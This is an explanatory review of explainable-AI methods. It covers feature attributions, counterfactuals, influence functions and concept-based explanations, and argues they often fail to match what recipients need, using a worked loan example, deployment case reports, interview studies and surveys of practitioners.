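# When the explanation method does not fit the purpose of the explanation

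## What explanation methods compute and what people use them for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops ways to show people why a model produces its outputs. A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to trace a prediction through by eye. Most XAI methods therefore produce post hoc explanations, which describe the behaviour of a model that has already been trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly.

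Researchers have complained for years that these explanations do not meet their recipients' needs. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a gap between the explanations that systems produce and those that users and other audiences need. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) observes that many new methods appear without any stated purpose. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. Judging whether an explanation fits requires knowing what its recipient wants to do and what the method computes.

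### Purposes and recipients

The purpose of an explanation is whatever its recipient should be able to do with it. The recipient may be an engineer, an expert user, an affected person, an auditor or a regulator.

Engineers want explanations for debugging, to find out why a model performs badly on certain inputs or whether it relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that data scientists also hoped to learn which features they could drop; one had 60 and suspected that five might work equally well. Engineers were the main recipients of explanations in the organisations that already used them.

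Explanations for compliance are meant to satisfy a legal or supervisory duty, and who receives them depends on the duty. A bank's internal risk team may want to know whether a small change in the inputs changes the score by an unexpectedly large amount, which would suggest that the model is unstable. A customer whom the bank has refused wants to know why. Both can be described as asking for transparency, but they need quite different information.

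An expert user, such as a doctor or a loan officer, sees the model's output when making a decision. The explanation is meant to support appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Freiesleben and König insist that this differs from making the user trust the model, because an explanation that leads people to trust a bad model does harm.

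A person affected by a decision may want recourse, meaning a feasible action that would lead to a different decision, or may want to contest the decision already made. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) listed three aims for such a person: to understand the decision, to find grounds for challenging it, and to learn what to change for next time. These aims can conflict even within a single method. Freiesleben and König point out that age is useless in advice about recourse, because nobody can become younger. Yet a refusal based on age may give the person an excellent reason to contest it.

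Finally, an analyst may use a model to learn about the data, for instance to find out which blood measurements are associated with the progression of a disease. An accurate account of what the model does is evidence about the disease only to the extent that the model has captured something true about the disease.

### What each method delivers

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in a prediction. For images, the features are pixels or regions, and software draws the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. Some methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Others alter or remove features and record how the output changes. LIME, one of these, generates variations of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original.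 The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, bases its scores on the Shapley value from game theory.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a refused borrower learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have got them the loan. Formally, given an input x, a model f and a distance measure d, the method searches for the input c closest to x, as measured by d, for which f(c) differs from f(x). The result depends on the choice of d and on which features the search may change. It does not describe the model's internal workings. Wachter and colleagues count that as an advantage, since a lender can give such an explanation without disclosing the algorithm. They also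 recommend offering several counterfactuals when the smallest change is not the most helpful one.

Training-point rankings concern the examples from which the model learned. The obvious procedure is to delete one example, retrain, and see how far the prediction moves, but repeating this for every example is far too slow on a large dataset. Influence functions approximate the effect. In the version that Bhatt and colleagues take from Koh and Liang's work of 2017, the influence of a training example z on the model's error at an input x is

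−∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss (the measure of error), ∇ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Reading from the right, the formula estimates how the parameters would shift if z counted slightly more in training, and then how that shift would alter the error at x. What the recipient gets is a list of past cases. Nothing in the list identifies which features of those cases mattered.

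Pixel-based explanations are poorly suited to showing whether a classifier takes a zebra's stripes into account. A concept-based explanation measures how much a prediction depends on a human-named concept. One common procedure collects images with and without stripes, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets, and measures how the prediction changes as the activations move in that direction. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that the field has no precise definition of a concept. Freiesleben and König doubt that networks learn human concepts at all, and note that disabling the unit that supposedly represents wings in a bird classifier may barely change its predictions. Their doubt seems most damaging to methods that only look for units active in the presence of a concept, because these methods don't measure the concept's effect on the prediction,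 which is the relevant quantity.

With an interpretable model, such as a short scoring rule or a small decision tree, the recipient reads the rule itself, so there is no separate explanation method that could go wrong. As Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but add that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable equivalent.

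### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory the Shapley value divides a joint gain or cost among the players who produced it. For a prediction, the players are the features. One begins with a baseline, the reference input or population that serves as the point of comparison, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. Each switch moves the model's output by some amount. The Shapley value of a feature is the average movement it causes over all possible orders:

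φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all features, S is a set of features that have switched before feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, feature i comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third. When it comes second, each of the other two features precedes it equally often.

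In any single order the movements lead step by step from the baseline output to the actual prediction, so they must add up to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders preserves the total. Writing x for the input and x′ for the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this property efficiency in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and they add the baseline output as a separate term so that the total equals the prediction.

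The order in which features are switched from the baseline's values to the applicant's matters only when features interact. Suppose a score is 1 if an applicant has both a salary and collateral, and 0 otherwise. When an applicant with both is compared to a baseline applicant with neither, whichever feature switches last gets the whole point, and averaging over both orders gives each feature half a point. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model without interactions, if the features are statistically independent, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

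The baseline can be chosen in different ways. The original form of SHAP compares the prediction with the model's average prediction and defines v(S) as the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Other versions compare it with the prediction for one particular input. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with certain desirable properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi reply that v can be defined in several ways that give very different results, so the theorem does not single out one explanation.

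### A loan application

For example, a lender might calculate an applicant's score as income plus twice the years of credit history, minus debt, with income and debt in units of $10,000. The lender approves applicants who score 6 or higher. One applicant earns $40,000, has one year of credit history and owes $20,000. Her score is 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns $50,000, has five years of credit history, owes $10,000 and scores 14.

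| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Credit history | 2 | 1 | 5 | −8 |
| Debt | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Score | | 4 | 14 | −10 |

The attributions add up to the ten-point gap, as they must, and credit history accounts for eight of the ten points. The applicant's short history correctly explains why she scored so far below the average. But if she wants to know how to get the loan, a correct answer is to clear her debt, even though debt explains only a tenth of the gap. She is two points short, and clearing the debt would raise her score to exactly 6. She can do that today if she has savings.

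The numbers differ for two reasons. First, the debt score of −1 measures her distance from the average debt of $10,000, but repayment would take her past the average to zero, which is worth two points. Second, the attributions don't include the approval threshold, which determines whether she is approved. They describe the ten-point gap between her and the average applicant, which she doesn't need to close.

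A counterfactual search also can't be relied on to give a useful answer unless someone specifies which features she can change and how soon. One more year of credit history would also add two points, and so would another $20,000 of income. A search that changes one feature at a time and treats a year and $10,000 as equal distances would return the extra year as the smallest change, even though she would have to wait for it.

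For a refused borrower, Sundararajan and Najmi propose a baseline that matches her on the features she cannot change. A baseline with her one year of history and the average income and debt scores 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, which is the threshold. The attributions become −1 for income, 0 for history and −1 for debt. This is much closer to what she needs, but it still divides the shortfall equally between income and debt and does not show that repaying her debt would be enough. A baseline with her income and history but no debt would attribute the whole shortfall to debt, but choosing it requires having already found the counterfactual.

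Her purpose could also be different if the lender's file is wrong and she has actually had credit for six years. The score of −8 would then lead her to the error, and with the correct figure she would score 14. Advice to clear her debt would have got her the loan but left the error in place. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses age can find out by reading the formula, which would answer the question better than any explanation of one applicant's score.

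### Mismatch, unfaithfulness and misreading

A mismatch exists when a method does not supply the information needed for the explanation's purpose, even if the method works as designed. For example, giving the applicant her three correctly computed attributions is a mismatch when she wants to know how to get the loan.

*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) formalizes nearly the same idea. A user's state of uncertainty, ω, consists of the input, the output and the gap in the user's understanding, including why the user wants to fill it. E\*(ω) is the set of techniques that can resolve that uncertainty. The problem arises when the chosen technique ê is outside this set (ê ∉ E\*(ω)). Vlases and Morrison blame interfaces that require the user, or a developer in advance, to translate a question into a choice of technique. They argue this without user data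 and call for studies of whether people translate badly, so one can accept their definition while leaving the diagnosis open.

Unfaithfulness is a separate fault, in which an explanation disagrees with what the model actually does. For example, the applicant's explanation would be unfaithful if it gave her postcode a score of −3, because the lender's formula does not include postcode. Sundararajan and Najmi show that one version of the Shapley value can give sizeable scores to features that the model never uses.

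Freiesleben and König reject the claim that explanation methods "can be wrong". They argue that any simple account of a complex model must leave something out, and that each method correctly describes some aspect of the model. This is persuasive about omissions, since the attributions in the loan example are not false just because they omit the threshold. It is less persuasive about the postcode, because the recipient would believe something untrue about the model.

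A faithful explanation may still not fit its purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map gives no information about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

A recipient can also misread a faithful explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit limit. Each participant saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how one applicant's predicted score changes as a single feature varies. For each explanation, participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score, and what the applicant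 could change to reach a given score. No explanation contained all four answers. The table shows which answers each explanation contained and, where an answer was missing, how many participants inferred one anyway.

| Question | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | yes | no (7 of 9) | no (9 of 9) |
| Did the present value help or hurt? | yes | no (4 of 9) | no (6 of 9) |
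| Would raising the feature raise the score? | no (4 of 9) | no (1 of 9) | yes |
| What change would reach the target? | no (3 of 9) | yes | yes |

The participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer, but made errors when they inferred more than it contained. One participant saw three negative SHAP scores and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". By the same reasoning, the refused borrower would see −1 beside her debt and conclude that she should borrow more. The counts are weak evidence of how often people make these mistakes unprompted, because there were only nine participants and the interviewers asked them to answer from each explanation alone, which may have encouraged guessing.

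The study does show that providing a suitable explanation does not always prevent misreading. In a later stage, Xuan and colleagues put all three explanations on one screen, so that participants had the information to answer every question. Participants tended to keep using the explanation they found most intuitive, even for questions it could not answer. One of them had ranked the features by their ICE curves, found that the SHAP scores seemed to match, and took the match as proof that the curves show importance.

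## Case reports from organisations that deployed explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations about how they use explanation methods. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. These data scientists hoped explanations would help them debug models, answer customers' complaints and monitor models after release. One organisation, for example, could already measure how far each feature had drifted since training, but wanted to know which drifting features mattered most to the model.

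The other thirty or so interviewees came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies and formulates good practice for AI. About a third were executives and half were researchers or engineers. Their organisations agreed that it was important to understand the recipient, and they hoped to explain predictions to end users. In practice, most gave explanations only to their own engineers and scientists, who used them for debugging or as a quick check that a model made sense. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the deployments:

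| Task of the model | Method | Recipient | Standard for judging the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Stability under small changes to the input |
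| Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Engineers | Size of the change to the input |
| Medicare applications | Counterfactual | Engineers | Size of the change to the input |
| Objects in images | Adversarial perturbation | Engineers | Size of the change to the input |

Six of the eight deployments use feature attribution, and five serve engineers. None gives explanations to the affected person. Bhatt and colleagues selected these deployments as illustrations, so five in eight is not an estimate of how often explanations go to engineers. They found the same pattern across their interviews, but those interviews mostly covered members of one network.

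Completeness, in the last column, is another name for local accuracy, the property that the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. The scores add up whether the model is right or wrong, so completeness doesn't show whether they help a loan officer decide when to override the model. A test suited to that purpose would compare the decisions officers make with and without the explanation, using old loans whose outcome the bank already knows. The table lists no such test for any of the eight deployments.

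### Four deployments

An insurer wanted to tell customers how it priced premiums for drivers similar to them. It used influence functions, hoping that the past drivers with the greatest influence on a customer's prediction would be the similar ones. The calculation was too slow for this purpose. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the influential drivers were outliers who resembled nobody and influenced every customer's prediction.

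This is unsurprising given the formula for influence. One of its factors, ∇L(z), measures how sensitive the model's error on a past driver z is to changes in the model's parameters. It tends to be large when the model fits z badly, regardless of the current customer. One very unusual driver can therefore outrank hundreds of ordinary drivers who closely resemble the customer. The method worked as designed, and it might have suited an engineer looking for anomalous records. An ordinary search for past drivers with similar vehicles and driving histories, showing the premiums they paid, would have served the customer better. She could have seen whether the insurer had treated her like comparable customers, though not why the model set that price.

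A firm that explains credit-risk models for financial institutions used Shapley values for several purposes. Risk analysts reviewed them before launch to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. Loan officers and other decision-makers could consult them, and customer-support staff could use them to tell people what had gone into a decision. For customers, the firm converted the values into percentages by dividing the absolute size of each value by the sum of the absolute sizes, and reported the direction separately. A customer might hear that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Bhatt and colleagues report that end users did not yet see these explanations, though the firm hoped to provide them eventually.

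The refused borrower in the loan example had attributions of −1 for income, −8 for credit history and −1 for debt, so she would learn that these factors accounted for 10%, 80% and 10% of the decision. The percentages omit the size of the attributions, which the original scores showed. An applicant with attributions of −0.1, −0.8 and −0.1 would receive the same percentages, but she would score 13 and the lender would approve her. A refused borrower cannot learn how to get the loan from either the scores or the percentages. She would need a counterfactual restricted to things she can change.

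Attributions are better suited to the risk analysts, who wanted to know which features moved the score. But the firm compared methods partly by whether the results agreed with human intuition, and found that LIME often gave unexpected explanations. Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for explanations. This is risky when the purpose is to find faults. If a model relies on a spurious signal, a faithful explanation should look wrong to an expert, so a firm that rejects explanations for looking wrong may miss the fault. The firm may still have been right to doubt LIME, because LIME's random sampling can make its scores unstable.

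The driver-monitoring company in the table wanted to know why its smile detector detected smiles that were not there. Its engineers drew saliency maps, expecting the mouth to stand out. On very small datasets, the maps helped them work out which scenes caused false alarms. The company also found that its raised-cheek detector, trained on the same footage with different labels, relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth had become a spurious signal.

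The engineers ran into trouble when they wanted to know what the false alarms across the company's 100 million frames had in common. Averaging saliency maps makes no sense, because a pixel that shows the driver's mouth in one frame may show the window in the next. A lender can average attributions over many applicants because income means the same thing in every application. The engineers considered sorting compressed versions of the maps into clusters, but people would still have had to label each cluster by hand.

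They needed features with the same meaning in every frame. The company's drowsiness detector already came close to this. It used separate neural networks to detect closed eyes, yawns and other signs, and a simple model to combine their outputs. An engineer can therefore count how often a supposed yawn contributes to a false alarm. The networks that detect yawns remain opaque, so she might still need a saliency map to see why one of them classified singing as yawning.

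Another organisation used counterfactuals to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and to explain how applicants could correct them. The search sometimes produced impossible changes. In response, the organisation used the training data to guide the search and let domain experts set constraints. These measures make a suggested change more plausible, but they do not ensure that it corrects the actual error. If an applicant has mistyped her date of birth, the smallest change that alters the model's output might be to a different field. Checking the form against existing records would be a more direct way to find the error.

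The same counterfactuals were much more useful to the organisation's engineers. An engineer comparing the robustness of two models wants to know how much the input must change before each model changes its output, and the average distance between an application and its counterfactual measures this. Two of the content-moderation deployments fit their purpose for the same reason. Their quality-assurance teams wanted to know how much somebody would have to alter an image or a post before the model misclassified it. They searched for the smallest alteration that worked (an adversarial perturbation), and its size was the measure they needed.

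### Unclear purposes

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that organisations "lack frameworks for deciding why they want an explanation". One research scientist told them that higher-ups had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and they observe that it sometimes became a checkbox. Any method will do if an organisation only wants to tick a box. One organisation, which worked on Medicare applications, had clients who wanted an explainability score, and it developed one for comparing models. It is hard to see what purpose a single score could serve, since a model that is easy for its engineers to debug can still leave an applicant with no idea how to contest its output.

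The cases that Bhatt and colleagues report only partly support the idea that unclear purposes cause mismatches. Their proposed remedy starts with asking recipients what they need, but two of the organisations already had a clear purpose. The insurer wanted to show customers similar drivers and wrongly assumed that influential drivers would be similar ones. The driver-monitoring engineers also knew what they wanted, but their method did not work at the scale they needed. The credit firm is the best candidate for an unclear purpose, because it proposed to give customers the explanation it had computed for analysts. However, it may have understood the difference between the two uses and simply reused what it had.

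The interviews cannot establish a cause, because each case describes one organisation that made one choice. That would require a comparison, for instance between similar organisations that did and did not write down the purpose before choosing a method. It would also help to know whether organisations with mismatches were less clear about their purposes than those without, but the interviewers did not measure clarity.

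### Later interviews

For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners in 2022 and early 2023 about the problems they had met in building software with machine learning. Only one reported using explanations in production to increase users' trust. Several said explanations were hard to convey to managers and users, and one complained that anything resembling "mathematical gibberish" would mean nothing to them.

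One in 42 probably understates how many practitioners used explanations. The interviewers asked first about quality problems in general and then about data collection, data preparation, evaluation, deployment and maintenance, so a practitioner who used explanations without difficulty might never have mentioned them. Côté and colleagues also excluded six of the 42 interviews from their analysis, three of them because the person had never worked on such a system. Fourteen of the interviewees worked for a single company, the study's industrial partner, and the researchers found most of the others through their GitHub profiles.

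One practitioner found that a feature had a positive Shapley value when she thought it should be negative, and said that the explanation produced "more questions than answers". Such a result has at least three possible causes. The model may have learned a spurious signal, in which case the explanation has correctly revealed it. The attribution may be unfaithful. Or the model and the attribution may both be fine, and the practitioner may have overlooked the baseline. In the loan example, debt lowers the score, but an applicant with $5,000 of debt has a positive attribution for it because the average applicant owes $10,000. The Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so an engineer looking for a fault needs a further test. Another practitioner avoided the problem by choosing an interpretable model for a regulated application.

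In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners who work on recommendation systems at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *LA Times* and *Der Spiegel*. They asked directly about explanations, and none of the organisations explicitly reported using explainability algorithms. The interviewees may not have known about every use, however. When asked whether engineers used feature attribution for debugging, one guessed that "they probably use everything".

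Three of the organisations instead built dashboards that showed editors what the system recommended. At one organisation, the system linked an article about arson attacks on a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors warned that this might be inappropriate. An attribution might have shown which words led the model to connect the articles. But the editors first had to find such pairings, and for that they needed to see the recommendations, which the dashboards showed without explaining the model.

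The engineers Kareem and colleagues interviewed mostly debugged their recommender systems by hand. Some picked a few users and checked their recommendations, or looked at how the most similar users behaved. Kareem and colleagues recommend a more systematic approach and suggest using attributions and counterfactuals. Their interviews show a need for better debugging methods, but they did not test whether these two would meet it. The engineers complained most often about data and infrastructure, and one data science team had only four people.

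Many interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One said that only one person, a student, had got in touch about a recommendation system in its first year. This is weak evidence, since readers who know little about how a system chooses articles have little reason to write in. Kareem and colleagues did not interview readers or editors. They found their interviewees through their research network and through other interviewees, so the nine organisations may be unusually interested in research, yet none reported using the methods that researchers have developed.

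Expert users have sometimes ignored the attributions they were given. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes a system that recommends settings for industrial equipment and explains them using SHAP scores. Experts evaluating it skipped the detailed scores and looked straight for the recommendation. They also preferred "73% of max speed" to a figure in raw units. In response, the developers removed the raw SHAP scores and put a one-sentence recommendation at the top. This makes the advice easier to follow, but the experts' preference for a short answer doesn't show that the new version helps operators judge when to ignore the advice.

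### Letters to jobseekers and borrowers

Written decisions provide a different kind of evidence, because anyone can compare what a letter contains with what its recipient needs. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) analyses letters from the Swedish Public Employment Service, which introduced a system in 2020 to help decide who should receive support from a job coach. A neural network used 26 kinds of information to estimate a person's chance of finding work within six months. The system then combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and applied a set of thresholds. People in the middle range qualified. The agency refused those it considered too near to the job market to need the support, or too far from it for the support to be enough.

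A computer program generated the reasons in each letter from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to edit them. One letter listed the person's length of unemployment, previous unemployment, city and working time as the main factors. Length of unemployment always came first, and LIME ranked the rest. Berman points out that the letters did not explain how each factor affected the decision. If a 45-year-old who had been out of work for a year qualified for support, both facts might have placed him in the middle range, or one might have made him seem closer to the job market and the other further from it. Caseworkers saw a similar list, and Berman quotes a complaint from an earlier evaluation that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

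A jobseeker who wants to contest a refusal needs to know how close the decision was. The final step of the system was a simple rule, so the agency could have printed the person's estimated chance of finding work, the length of unemployment and the thresholds in the letter. To understand the estimate itself, the jobseeker would also need to know which inputs would have changed it. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, call the system's explanations inadequate and say that an explanation should help people understand what would justify a different decision. The letters are good evidence of a mismatch because they lack this information no matter who reads them. But Berman worked from public documents and correspondence with the agency, so his study does not show how jobseekers interpreted the letters or whether better ones would have led to more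 successful appeals.

Auditors can also find that an explanation does not answer their question. *TRACE* (2026) describes an unnamed financial firm whose fraud-detection model processed 50,000 transactions a day. Auditors asked why the model had denied one particular transaction. The firm had SHAP scores, but according to the paper it could not show that the explanation met the standard required by banking regulation. The paper uses this case to introduce its own governance framework and gives too little detail to establish whether the SHAP scores were unfaithful or the wrong kind of information, so the case is weak evidence of a mismatch between method and purpose.

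A much better documented case comes from Massachusetts, where the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement dated 10 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). Earnest admitted no wrongdoing and denies the allegations, which partly concern the reasons it gave to applicants it had refused. American law requires these reasons to be specific. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At times the menu left out educational factors that the company's models used, such as the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's university. When the real reason was not on the menu, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to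 produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the applicant had been refused, without any insight into the lending model's decision.

If the allegations are true, some borrowers received false reasons, which is worse than a mismatch. A more sophisticated explanation method would not necessarily have prevented this. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, so employees could in principle have read the reasons directly from it, but the menu would still have prevented them from passing those reasons on. The case shows how a lender can end up giving false reasons. It doesn't show how many lenders do, because it came to light through a regulator's investigation, and lenders whose letters give accurate reasons are unlikely to attract the same attention.

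## Surveys and interviews on how practitioners choose a method

A case report on how one organisation came to use a method can't show what most practitioners consider when they choose. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanations or interpretable models and asked each about a recent project. The main results exclude nine who had used only interpretable models and so had no post hoc method to choose. Of the remaining 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry, so the results mostly describe research projects. Most of the questions allowed more than one answer.

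| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the explanations | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| | Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Reason for choosing the specific method | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |
| | User-friendly interface | 23.5% |
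| Check on whether explanations were correct | Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | User study | 11.8% |
| | None | 23.5% |

Twenty-four of the 34 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, naming 16 techniques between them. Nine had used counterfactuals, and three had used training-point rankings.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that convenience drives the choice more than rigour does. Their figures support this only for the choice of a specific method within a class, such as SHAP over LIME, because they did not ask why respondents had picked one class over another, such as attributions over counterfactuals. The choice of class matters more for a mismatch. If the lender in the loan example switched from SHAP to LIME, the refused borrower would still not know how to get the loan. The four published reasons also don't include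 the method's fit with the goal, so the survey can't show how many respondents chose a method for that reason.

The sample is also small. Even if the 34 were a random sample of practitioners, the figure of 52.9% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Of the nine people who used only interpretable models, six cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice. But this group was also more experienced than the others, and nine people are too few to support a general claim.

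Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of these assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations, and the other three were unsure. Relying on expectations can hide a spurious signal, as can the credit firm's preference for intuitive explanations.

Despite this, 26 of the 34 (76.5%) said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately in reaching their goals, and only one said they had not helped at all. Fifteen respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven of the 26 found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them.

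These answers can be consistent. An engineer who uses an attribution to find and fix a bug has good reason to say it helped, even without testing its faithfulness. Someone who wanted to increase trust gets no such confirmation, because an explanation also seems to work when it persuades users to trust a bad model. The 76.5% is therefore better evidence about debugging than about trust, but the published totals don't separate the two. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

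### The methods that researchers supply

Moshkovitz and colleagues also reviewed 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. Based on the model's answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study and 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has been developing methods before establishing what they are supposed to achieve.

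The coding is too rough to support the exact figure for definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The 25 checks were spread over 20 questions, or about one each, which is too few to estimate the model's accuracy on any particular question. If the model was wrong about definitions 12% of the time, the true share could be between almost zero and 23%, depending on whether it mostly invented definitions or missed them.

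The wording of the question also matters, because a paper may state exactly what its method is for without claiming to define explainability. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves praise counterfactual explanations for having a precise objective, but a paper that stated this objective could still count as having no formal definition. The low share of papers with user studies is better evidence of neglect, because a paper either reports one or doesn't. That share was higher, at 19% and 20%, in smaller samples from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference.

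Comparing the review with the survey suggests that practitioners do not simply follow current research. Feature attribution was the main topic of 18% of the papers, yet 70.6% of the survey's respondents used it. Concept-based explanations were the main topic of 31% of the papers, and 29.4% of respondents used them. Practitioners may be relying on older research. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, so both have had time to acquire good software and a reputation.

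### Explanations that disagree

Choosing a popular method matters because other methods can give different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 had often found that the results disagreed.

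The data scientists did not expect the scores to match, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Most looked at the five to ten features with the largest scores. They considered it a disagreement when two methods put different features in that group, ranked the features differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy weigh towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

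Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

FeatureAgreement(Eₐ, E_b, k) = |top(Eₐ, k) ∩ top(E_b, k)| / k

Here Eₐ and E_b are the two explanations, and top(E, k) is the set of k features with the largest scores in E, ignoring their signs.

Another applicant in the loan example earns $60,000, has two years of credit history and owes $30,000. He scores 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, so the lender approves him. One explanation uses SHAP with the average applicant as the baseline. The other uses Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the rate at which the score changes with that feature, which in the lender's formula is the feature's weight.

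| Feature | Weight | Applicant | SHAP | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 6 | +1 | +6 |
| Credit history | 2 | 2 | −6 | +4 |
| Debt | −1 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Total | | 7 | −7 | +7 |

SHAP ranks credit history and debt as the top two features, while Gradient × Input ranks income and credit history as the top two. The two explanations share one of their top two features, so feature agreement is 1/2. Sign agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Credit history has opposite signs, so sign agreement is 0.

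Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six attribution methods and four datasets, and found that agreement varied greatly. On a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of the top regions. For individual pixels, the rankings from two gradient methods had almost no correlation (0.001).

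High feature agreement can mean little when a dataset has few features. COMPAS, one of the datasets, describes American defendants by seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would score 0.71 on average. The measures of order and sign are more informative for this dataset and showed more disagreement.

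To see how people resolve disagreements, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants (24 by another count in the paper) pairs of explanations for predictions on the COMPAS dataset. Thirteen were academics and 12 worked in industry. Each saw five pairs and, if the two explanations seemed to disagree, said which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, the reason was that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

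Fourteen participants had met disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven used a personal rule, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two would measure faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses (12 of 14) showed an arbitrary rule or no solution. "Arbitrary" is a little harsh, since some of the rules considered a method's theoretical basis. But a theoretical argument for a method supports using it only for the question that the method answers.

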